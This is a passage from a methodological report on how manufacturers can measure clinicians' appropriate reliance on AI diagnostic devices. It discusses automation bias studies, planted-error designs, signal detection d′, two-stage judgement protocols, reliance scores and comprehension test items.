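Experience helped in Milan too, though the two most experienced radiologists still followed 30.0% of the altered recommendations, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. The effect of experience was clearer in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable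 both times. Each group had too few readers to show that experts are safe from false marks, and the readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity in the British study were also experts. A manufacturer whose device serves both trainees and consultants therefore has to test both groups.

A larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026), tested a way to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

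The cues may well protect patients, but the higher score isn't good evidence of engagement. A doctor could score higher by distrusting ChatGPT whenever the light was red, without thinking harder about the patient. That doctor would be relying on three models instead of one. The researchers could test for this by planting errors in the lights too.

### Why catching errors is not enough

All of these experiments measure how clinicians handle wrong outputs. A clinician who overrode every output, by always giving a final answer that differed from the AI's, would score perfectly. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires both the override rate on wrong outputs, which is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrides, and the override rate on right outputs, which should be low.

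An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening trial with about 55,000 women, clinicians recalled only 4.6% of women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, DOTmed reports. Overriding more than 95% of the AI's flags could reflect unfair distrust, but it could also be mostly correct, because nearly all women at screening are healthy. To tell which, researchers need to separate the correct flags from the incorrect ones.

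Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates in an index called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(override rate on wrong outputs) − z(override rate on right outputs)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a clinician overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, d′ is zero, whether the rate is 5% or 95%.

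Take two invented clinicians:

| | Overrides wrong outputs | Overrides right outputs | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) | 1.53 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) | 1.09 |

B catches more errors, but A is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In a set of 200 drafts with 10 errors, A would catch 6 errors and reject 19 good drafts, while B would catch 8 errors and reject 76 good ones.

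The theory assumes that each output raises some doubt in the clinician, who overrides the output when the doubt passes a threshold. The index d′ measures how much more doubt wrong outputs raise than right ones. B catches more errors only because B has a lower threshold than A. At the same d′, A would catch 90% of the errors if A rejected 40% of right outputs, as B does, and B would catch only 43% if B rejected as few right outputs as A.

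A higher d′ doesn't make A the safer clinician in every setting. If an override takes half a minute with the image and an uncaught error can mean a missed cancer, a hospital might accept 57 more needless overrides to catch two more errors. Manufacturers should therefore report the rates of caught errors and needless overrides alongside d′.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of discrimination in the 2023 mammography experiment. An incorrect rating after a correct suggestion must have been an override, and so must a correct rating after an incorrect suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists overrode about 20% of correct suggestions and corrected 19.8% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0. The same figure is about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values are probably higher, because the accuracy figures miss overrides in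 which a radiologist rejects a wrong category but picks a different wrong one.

Researchers can distinguish deference to the AI from other mistakes by recording whether the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counted automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A trainee who rejects the AI's answer and then makes a different mistake has at least not deferred to it.

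d′ is unstable when there are few planted errors. If A's 60% came from catching 6 of 10 errors, one more catch would raise d′ from 1.53 to 1.81, and one fewer would lower it to 1.28. When a clinician catches all the errors or none, z is infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases. For example, 12 catches out of 12 become 12.5 out of 13, or 96%.

### Choosing which errors to plant

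A device's real failures are the natural first choice for these experiments, because patients will be exposed to them and because everything else on the screen looks as it would in use. But clinicians often get the same cases wrong without AI. Before seeing any AI marks, readers in the British study wrongly recalled most of the healthy women whom the software had also wrongly marked. If clinicians rarely get a case right on their own, their failure to overrule the AI on it is weak evidence about their engagement. A very accurate device may also have too few known failures for a test.

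Because researchers can attach an invented error to any case, they can use a stronger design than any of the experiments above appears to have used. Half of the participants see a mammogram with the right output and half see it with a wrong one, and the groups swap for the next mammogram. Differences in difficulty between cases then cancel out.

Invented errors can be unrealistic, however, and sometimes the rest of the display reveals them. The Milan researchers altered the recommended category but showed the model's own heat maps. If a map still marked the right spot, it would have helped the radiologist see that the category was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues trained their models to be biased, so the prediction and the heat map went wrong together, as they might in a real failure. This could be why heat maps helped in one experiment and not in the other. A manufacturer could get most of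 the benefit of both approaches by using its own test data to find out how the device tends to fail, then creating more errors of the same kind. For colonoscopy software that tends to miss flat growths, that would mean removing correct marks from flat growths rather than from random ones.

The protocol for the 2025 trial *Trust or Verify?* called for errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that trained doctors could identify. This is a sensible standard for most of the cases. To check that clinicians can identify the errors, the manufacturer can give them the cases without the AI and drop any case that most of them get wrong. A few blatant errors are also worth including, such as a draft report that describes the wrong lung as collapsed. Catching one shows little more than that the clinician glanced at the image, but missing one is strong evidence of nominal oversight, because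 the difficulty of the case can't explain the miss.

How much harm an error could do also matters. Moving a mammogram from BI-RADS 4 to 3 can replace a biopsy with a wait of several months, but moving it from 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient. A busy radiologist may notice the harmless error and let it stand, and the experimenter would record this as automation bias. The simulation with trainee doctors partly avoids this problem in its accuracy scores by grouping the categories by what happens to the patient. Manufacturers can use their own risk analysis to choose which errors to plant, because the most useful ones are those that would cause serious harm in a critical task.

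These experiments also need to include both false alarms and missed findings, because good results on false alarms don't show that clinicians will catch omissions. The experienced British readers were misled when the AI missed cancers, but not when it marked false ones. False marks did mislead inexperienced readers of brain scans. In Jabbour's experiment, the harm came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patient did not have.

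### Objections, and the controls that answer them

The experiments differ a good deal in how common they made errors and in what they compared them with.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong or came from a biased model | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 right ones | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Two other cases |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 3 of 6 in one group, none added in the other | None |
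| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Same readers, same cases |
| Pesapane's team | 30% altered | Same readers, same cases |

People who know they are in an experiment may expect tricks and check more carefully than usual. Dratsch's team tried to prevent this by presenting the system as a real product and starting with ten correct suggestions, and the 2025 protocol put the flawed cases in random order so that doctors could not detect a pattern. Neither step measures whether participants were suspicious anyway. Researchers could look for suspicion by comparing these doctors with a group that sees no planted errors, such as the control group in the 2025 trial. If doctors who see planted errors also override more of the correct outputs than doctors in the error-free group do, the errors have probably made them more wary. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they suspected, and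 compare the first half of the session with the second.

A related complaint is that the error rates in these experiments are far too high, since no manufacturer would sell a device that was wrong 30% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the Milan study accepts this, and treats the results as evidence that bias exists and can change, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening. Frequent errors give participants reason to be wary, and people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so clinicians may well follow a larger share of wrong outputs in practice than in the laboratory. A poor result should therefore concern a manufacturer despite the artificial error rate, and a good result may not hold up in clinical use.

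An experiment can control for the error rate by randomly assigning participants to different rates, say 5% and 30%, and checking whether they catch a smaller share of errors at the lower rate. To see 12 errors, a participant has to read 40 cases at a 30% error rate and 240 at 5%. A good device makes errors so rarely that showing each participant this many in a laboratory test becomes impractical, so some of the evidence has to come from routine work.

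The third difficulty, that a missed error may reflect a lack of skill, is the most serious for measuring engagement. The simulation with trainee doctors would count a wrong answer as automation bias even if the trainee would have given it without AI. The remedy is an unaided arm, in which clinicians read the same cases without AI. In the British study, unaided sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed was 71%, so a typical reader overlooked about 4 of them unaided, compared with 8 or 9 with the software on. About half of those 8 or 9 misses would have happened anyway, and the AI's presence seems to have added the rest.

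The unaided readings should come from the same clinicians, some weeks apart from their readings with the AI, or from a separate group assigned at random. If the same clinicians do both, half should start with the AI and half without it, so that practice and memory do not favour one condition. Recording a clinician's first judgement just before the AI's output appears gives a more immediate comparison for an individual case.

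An unaided arm also helps to identify clinicians who ignore the device, because their accuracy is the same with or without it, whether its output is right or wrong. In Milan, accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heat maps, so those radiologists were using the advice to some extent. A manufacturer should hope to find that clinicians perform better than they do unaided when the output is right, and little or no worse when it is wrong. None of the experiments here that measured unaided performance found that pattern across all the errors it tested.

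## Recording the clinician's judgement before and after the AI's

In a two-stage design, the clinician studies the case without the AI, enters an answer (the first judgement) and a level of confidence, then sees the AI's output and answers again. This records what the clinician thought of the case just before seeing the output. Unaided readings taken weeks earlier, as in the British mammography study, show how well someone performs without AI but don't capture that judgement.

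Suppose a radiologist signs an AI draft that misses a nodule. If they recorded a nodule before seeing the draft, they saw it and then deferred to the device. If they recorded no nodule, they missed it too, and may need training or more time.

### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether this order changes experts' answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs. For each X-ray, they judged whether 33 findings were present or absent, estimated how likely each one was, and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight answered all the questions before revealing the output, and could then revise their answers.

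The AI was a real model that Mars was considering for use. It gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the correct answer. To make the task hard, they favoured X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed.

| | AI shown at once | First judgement, then AI |
|---|---|---|
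| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked present when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

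The two-point difference in the first row may understate the AI's influence, because only 7% of the findings were present and readers and AI usually agreed that nothing was there. Findings close to the 60% threshold show the influence more clearly, because the AI's confidence in them was almost the same but only those above the threshold had a triangle. Readers who saw the AI's output immediately marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For readers who recorded their own answers first, the figures were 25% and 40%. These readers hardly ever revised their answers, so their 15-point rise probably reflects differences in the X-rays themselves. The other group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a fair estimate of the triangle's influence.

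The evidence that committing first protects against wrong output is weaker. The accuracy figures of 62% and 66% have standard errors of two and four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The triangle also seems to have influenced readers mostly on less important findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, readers agreed with it in 76% of answers if they saw its output at once and 65% if they committed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating. If the pattern holds, experts may already check critical findings for themselves, and requiring a first judgement would add little for those findings.

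Other features of the experiment limit what a manufacturer can conclude from it. The readers saw one image per dog, had no clinical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. But they were specialists doing a version of their own job, which is uncommon in this kind of research.

### When clinicians hardly ever change their minds

The eight readers who committed first went on to change only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They often spent little time looking at the AI's output. When they had marked something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%.

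These readers clearly formed their own judgements, but it is much less clear that they used the AI's output to test them. The working definition of engagement also requires a clinician to interpret the output, and someone who glances at a disagreement and moves on may not have done so. A two-stage record is therefore good evidence of independent judgement but rather poor evidence of the other parts of engagement, unless the clinician sometimes changes an answer, adjusts their confidence or asks a colleague.

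Even the evidence of independent judgement depends on how the form works. Every finding in this experiment started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. The researchers could not tell whether a reader had ruled the finding out or had never touched the slider. A manufacturer should leave the answers blank and make the clinician fill them in. Filling in answers for 33 findings would be tedious, so it makes sense to ask only about those that matter to a critical task.

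### Measures of switching and holding firm

The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer. It was about 5% for the veterinary radiologists.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the clinician moves as a fraction of the distance to the AI's figure:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

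If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, they have moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.25 on the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the doctor kept their original estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's.

Neither measure takes account of whether the AI was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do:

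- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the clinician held firm.

Both scores leave out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI in those cases.

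### Two hundred cases

Suppose a device gives yes-or-no answers in 200 cases and is right in 180 of them. The clinician's first judgements are right in 160, divided as follows:

| | First judgement right | First judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (180 cases) | 145 | 35 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 15 | 5 |

The AI can help in the 35 cases where it is right and the clinician is wrong, and it can do harm in the 15 where the reverse is true. In the remaining 150 cases they agree, including 5 in which both give the same wrong answer and nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to think again. Three clinicians could start from these same first judgements and finish very differently:

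| | Switches in the 35 useful cases | Holds firm in the 15 dangerous cases | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 35 | 0 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Never switches | 0 | 15 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Switches selectively | 25 | 12 | 182 of 200 (91%) | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The clinician who always adopts the AI's answer and the one who switches selectively differ in accuracy by only two cases in 200, too few to distinguish from chance in any real study. But the selective clinician caught 12 of the AI's errors, while the other caught none. Their self-reliance scores, 0.80 and 0 respectively, show this difference clearly.

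Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the clinician and AI together do better than either would alone. The selective clinician just meets this standard, because holding firm saves 12 cases and failing to switch loses 10. With 22 useful switches instead of 25, the clinician would have got 179 cases right, one fewer than the AI alone, and would have failed the standard despite catching the same 12 errors. This standard is too strict for a device whose wrong outputs could kill someone and whose right outputs mostly save a repeat scan. Schemmer and colleagues accept that other tasks may call for other standards. A manufacturer would do better to set a minimum for each score before the study, based on the harm each kind of mistake could do.

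### Telling good judgement from stubbornness

Like an override rate, a self-reliance score means little on its own, because a high score can come from a general reluctance to switch. A clinician who switches at random in 40% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.40 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.60. The two scores add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching. In yes-or-no cases, a total clearly above 1, such as the selective clinician's 1.51, is therefore a sign that the clinician can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

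This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations had an AI reliance of 0.30 and a self-reliance of 0.72, which add up to almost exactly 1. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28% of those where it would have misled them. People who were reluctant to switch and could not tell right advice from wrong would have produced the same pattern, although Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance score as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI scored 0.39 and 0.69, a slightly better total of 1.08.

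These participants were right only about 55% of the time without the AI, so many of their correct first judgements must have been guesses. Sticking with a guess isn't evidence of engagement. An analyst can use the confidence rating to look separately at the cases in which the clinician was sure of the first judgement.

The published figures put rough limits on both scores for the veterinary radiologists. Those who committed first ended up disagreeing with the AI on 11% of findings, and their accuracy was four points below the AI's (90% against 94%). When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no finding, one of them must be right, so a four-point gap means the AI was right and the readers wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The readers therefore kept a wrong answer about 790 times when the AI had the right one. They switched towards the AI only 65 times, so their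 relative AI reliance was below 0.1 even if every switch was right, and their relative self-reliance was above 0.8 even if every switch was wrong. These scores are close to those of the clinician who never switches. "Right" here means agreeing with a panel that was itself divided on these X-rays, so some of the 790 are debatable, but probably not most of them.

Explanations of the AI's output are another reason to report both scores. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples produced higher AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, and lower self-reliance than no explanation. Participants seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison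 and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A manufacturer that published only the overall score could present this as a gain in engagement, although participants caught no more errors.

Both scores can rest on very few cases. A clinician who keeps a correct first judgement in 12 of the 15 cases where the AI is wrong has a self-reliance of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.96. The number of cases also depends on the clinician's skill. If the AI makes 20 errors and a clinician's first judgement is right in only 6 of those cases, the self-reliance score is based on 6 cases. A very skilled clinician might make hardly any wrong first judgements for the AI to correct. So two clinicians' scores are not directly comparable unless the manufacturer also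 reports the counts.

### What a 2026 review found

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025 that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty included a design in which people answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the method is well established. However, Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use and called for a common standard. Ten experiments measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final answers. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two sorted every combination of first judgement, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

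In the 200 cases, the selective clinician ended up agreeing with 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers (40%). The clinician's first judgement had been right in 15 of those 20 cases, and they gave it up in 3 (20%). Those 3 cases are also 6% of the 50 initial disagreements, the figure that matches the definition of over-reliance in the review's appendix. Researchers could call any of these percentages an "over-reliance rate", so a regulator who reads that over-reliance was 6% needs to know which denominator the manufacturer used.

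Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople, on tasks such as identifying birds, approving loans or spotting fake reviews, and seven used a simulated AI. Their scores are a poor guide to what a manufacturer should expect from radiologists. Most experiments covered a single session, and nearly all used tasks where each answer was either right or wrong. A drafted report can be right about the lungs, wrong about the heart and vague about the ribs, so a manufacturer would have to break it into separate findings before either reliance score would be meaningful.

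### Committing first may create the engagement

A two-stage test makes clinicians think about the case before the AI can influence them. If the device on sale doesn't do the same, the test itself may have caused the engagement it measures.

There is good experimental evidence for this worry. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion (and could then change their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

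When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With one of the forcing steps the figure was 27%, and with no AI it was 49%. The forcing steps cut the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with and without them (57% and 56%), which suggests people with the forcing steps benefited less from the AI when it was right.

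The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so it is not clear that committing to an answer matters more than a pause. Most of the benefit went to participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, so an average for a group of clinicians could hide several who enter a first answer without much thought, and a manufacturer should also look at the spread between individuals. The participants were laypeople choosing ingredients, and doctors may behave differently, although the veterinary results are consistent with these findings.

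Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first judgement changes the task, and they treat their scores as an approximation of real behaviour. The likely bias is towards too much self-reliance and too little AI reliance. A manufacturer can estimate the size of this bias by randomly assigning some clinicians to the two-stage version and others to the device exactly as customers will use it, with the same cases and planted errors. Reliance scores can't be calculated for the second group because it records no first judgements, but the manufacturer can still compare the groups' final answers on right and wrong outputs. If the two groups catch about the same share of errors, the two-stage results probably apply to the real device. If the second group catches far fewer, asking for a first judgement accounted for much of the first group's success in catching errors.

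Schemmer and colleagues also suggest predicting each first judgement instead of recording it, using a set of cases that people have solved without AI. For a medical device, a separate panel could read every case unaided. If nine in ten panel members find a nodule but only half of the clinicians using the device report it, the device has probably caused some of them to miss it.

When a device shows its output immediately, a two-stage study does not test the final design as customers will use it. Under FDA's 2016 guidance, such a study can therefore support a human factors validation test but not replace it.

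### Anchoring and time

Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening finished work takes effort, and they cite research on people's reluctance to reverse their decisions. This could explain why the radiologists revised so little, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the same effect lowered reliance on AI in their experiment. A low switch rate in a two-stage test may therefore be partly caused by the test's design.

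Asking for confidence both times lets clinicians record a change of mind that falls short of a reversal. A radiologist who is 90% sure that a lung is clear, and only 60% sure after the AI marks a spot on it, has taken the output into account. If they then order a follow-up scan, the patient benefits even though the recorded answer is still "clear". Counting only changed answers would misclassify this radiologist as having ignored the AI.

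It is uncertain whether committing first slows readers down. In the veterinary experiment, readers who committed first took no longer than the other group, but reading times varied so much (from about one minute per X-ray to more than six) that the study could have missed a real difference. They did feel slower, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether the AI had sped up their work, against 4.2 in the other group. They also seemed less willing to use such a tool in their jobs, though that difference could be chance. A manufacturer whose customers buy the device to save reading time will find a full first reading hard to sell.

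### Devices that leave no room for a first judgement

Colonoscopy software works on live video, so it would be impractical to stop the procedure to record an opinion about every view. In a laboratory, the manufacturer could show doctors recorded procedures without the software's marks and then with them, but the doctors wouldn't be steering the camera, which is a large part of the search.

A sepsis alert is often meant to make a nurse or doctor think about a patient they weren't thinking about, so they have no first judgement to record. Triage software has already reordered the worklist by the time the radiologist opens a scan. The radiologist can still record an initial diagnosis, but this tests their reading of the scan, not whether they would question the order.

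When an AI tool drafts reports, a doctor who writes a full report before seeing the draft has no use for the draft. A shorter first judgement may be enough. For example, a radiologist could look at the chest X-ray and tick "normal" or "abnormal", or name the most important finding, before the draft appears. This would show that they had looked at the image and formed a view on the main question, but not that they had checked every sentence of the draft.

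### When the step belongs in the device

If clinicians catch enough errors only when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, the manufacturer should build that step into the product, because otherwise the device lacks a safeguard its own study relied on. If a hospital switches the step off in the settings, the two-stage evidence no longer describes how its clinicians work.

The case for recording a first judgement is strongest where the manufacturer counts independent review as a protection against serious harm, the clinician has time for that review, and the judgement takes a few seconds to enter. Breast screening fits well because readers already assign each woman a single category. The step is also more useful when clinicians are good at the task unaided. If the AI is much better than they are, as it was by the panel's standard in the veterinary experiment, a step that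 makes them ignore its advice could harm patients more through lost corrections than it helps them through caught errors. The manufacturer can check this by comparing the corrections lost with the errors caught, weighted by the harm in each case.

Using the step in only some cases would reduce the burden on clinicians. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it where it is likely to improve the final decision, taking account of the AI's uncertainty and the user's inclination to think hard. A manufacturer might add a random sample of other cases to cover errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's result at once but asking for a written reason when a radiologist disagrees with a high-confidence AI result about a critical finding. That could discourage careless dismissal of the AI's result, but it does nothing to prevent careless agreement. If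 a device already has a problem with automation bias, this approach could make it worse, because disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

In daily use, some clinicians will learn to enter any answer that makes the AI's output appear. A radiologist who ticks "normal" every time will be right in most cases, since most scans are normal, so the record of first judgements will look good. The manufacturer can detect this by comparing the share of abnormalities that clinicians identify in their first judgements with the share they found unaided during validation. If the share of nodules found has dropped from 80% to 30%, clinicians are often entering a first judgement without properly assessing the scan.

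## Testing whether clinicians understand and think about the output

Recording a clinician's judgement before they see the AI's output doesn't show what they thought of the output afterwards. The veterinary radiologists who rarely revised an answer may have weighed the AI's findings carefully or barely read them. To find out, researchers can check whether people learn anything from the output, can answer questions about it, and can defend a decision using the patient's data.

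### Learning as a sign of engagement

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) looked for incidental learning, which is learning that happens while someone is trying to do something else. People who think about a piece of advice, rather than only copying the answer, should pick up some of the knowledge behind it and do better on a similar problem later, without help.

The participants were online volunteers and paid workers, who saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions for each of eight facts. The first tested what they already knew, the AI could help with the second, and the third, always answered without help, tested what they had learned.

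The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, although the instructions warned that it might be wrong. Each of three experiments tested a different way of presenting its advice. For comparison, every participant also answered some questions without the AI and then learned whether they were right, sometimes with a short explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

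learning = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 67% has gained 17 of a possible 50 points, which is 0.34. (If the score falls, the divisor is the first score.)

| What the AI showed | Participants | Improvement while the AI helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
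| Answer and explanation at once | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer and explanation, after the participant's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three versions helped people choose correctly at the time. But only participants who saw the explanation without an answer, and so had to work out which meal it supported, learned more than they did from hearing "right" or "wrong". The third experiment gave the same pattern when repeated with new participants.

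The result in the second row raises a doubt about two-stage designs. Buçinca and colleagues had found that people copy wrong advice less when they have to take steps such as answering first, but here people who answered first learned nothing extra from the AI. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that committing to an answer may make people reflect on what they already know without making them combine it with the AI's information. The veterinary radiologists' behaviour is consistent with this explanation.

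Doctors may well engage more deeply than these participants, who had no special knowledge of nutrition and whose choices had no consequences. The finding that people can see an explanation without thinking about it probably does apply to clinicians, since heat maps did little to protect the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. But a radiologist with 15 years' experience can study an AI's explanation closely and learn nothing because they already knew everything in it, so an absence of learning is weak evidence that an expert wasn't engaged. Measuring learning works better for trainees, or for facts that are new even to experts, such as where a particular device tends to fail.

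Learning also doesn't show that anyone checked the advice. The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so users were always right to learn what it offered. A trainee who learns a device's false explanation and later repeats the mistake unaided has processed the output thoroughly but hasn't questioned it enough.

### Trainees who learned from a diagnostic AI

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people can learn from an AI that gives them the whole answer. In the second of its two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, one group of medical trainees classified 15 lung scans as benign or malignant with an AI's help, then 15 more without it. The AI outlined the nodule, listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. The trainees classified 87.7% of the last 15 scans correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked unaided throughout.

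He and colleagues point out that the scan stayed visible and that the best performers won money, so the trainees had the means and a reason to think. They also practised one kind of judgement 15 times, whereas Gajos and Mamykina's participants got the AI's help once for each fact.

While the AI was on, the trainees disagreed with 75.6% of its wrong classifications and 13.8% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The 75.6% is based on very few scans per trainee, because the AI misclassified only 5 of the full set of 30. Still, the group learned from the AI and could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as we would expect if engagement led to both. He and colleagues did not measure engagement, though. A manufacturer with a device for trainees could run the same comparison and check whether the trainees who learn most also catch the most errors. *Verification Learning Theory*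 (2026) proposes testing unaided judgement on new material months after the practice ends, which would also detect any loss of skill.

### Questions about the output

Practising clinicians can be tested more simply by asking them questions. The knowledge questions in a conventional human factors test are mostly about warnings and instructions. For an AI device, the useful questions are about a particular output and a particular patient.

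**What does a score of 0.8 mean for this patient?** The right answer depends on the device, but "the device is 80% accurate" is wrong for both kinds of score described here. If a sepsis score is a well-calibrated probability, about 80 of every 100 patients who score 0.8 will develop sepsis within the stated period. Other scores only rank patients, and the manual might list a sepsis rate of 30 in 100 for patients with a score near 0.8. A doctor who reads that score as 80% overestimates the risk almost threefold.

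Testers can ask clinicians for which patients the manufacturer has not shown that the device works. A clinician might answer "children" from memory and still accept the output for a fifteen-year-old. In a harder version, testers include such a patient among ordinary cases and record whether the clinician notices the problem without a prompt.

**What finding would make you overrule this output?** A good answer names something the clinician could check, so "if it looked wrong" gets no credit.

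**Why did you decide this?** The clinician has to answer from the patient's data, without citing the AI.

On-screen explanations can't replace these questions. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made no difference to how well 13 of 23 health professionals understood when and why a model gives wrong recommendations, and worsened the understanding of another 4.

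Here is an invented item of the last kind. A 61-year-old woman's scan today shows a solid lung nodule, and a device that analyses only that scan gives the nodule a cancer score of 0.8. A scan in her record from three years ago shows the nodule at the same size. The clinician can open both scans. The question is: "Would you recommend a biopsy now? Give your reasons from her scans and history, without mentioning the device."

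| Points | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no reason from the patient's data, restates the score ("high-risk nodule"), or describes a finding that isn't there |
| 1 | Gives only true facts visible on today's scan, such as the nodule's size |
| 2 | Also reports that the nodule has not grown since the earlier scan |
| 3 | Also explains that three years without growth makes cancer much less likely, and weighs this in the decision |

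The decisive fact is that the nodule has stayed stable over time, which the device had no information about. He et al. relied on much the same fact, three years without significant change, to confirm that their benign nodules were benign. A clinician who starts from the device's 0.8 and looks for reasons to support it can write fluently about the nodule's size and texture and still get only 1 point. A manufacturer should have a panel of specialists agree on the model answer, and should set the pass mark (2 points, say) before the test.

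Two raters should then score every answer separately, without knowing whether the clinician followed the AI. Suppose they score 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 14, and they disagree about 16, with each rater passing 8 that the other fails. They agree on 84%, which sounds good. But each rater passes 78% of the answers, so they would agree about 66% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

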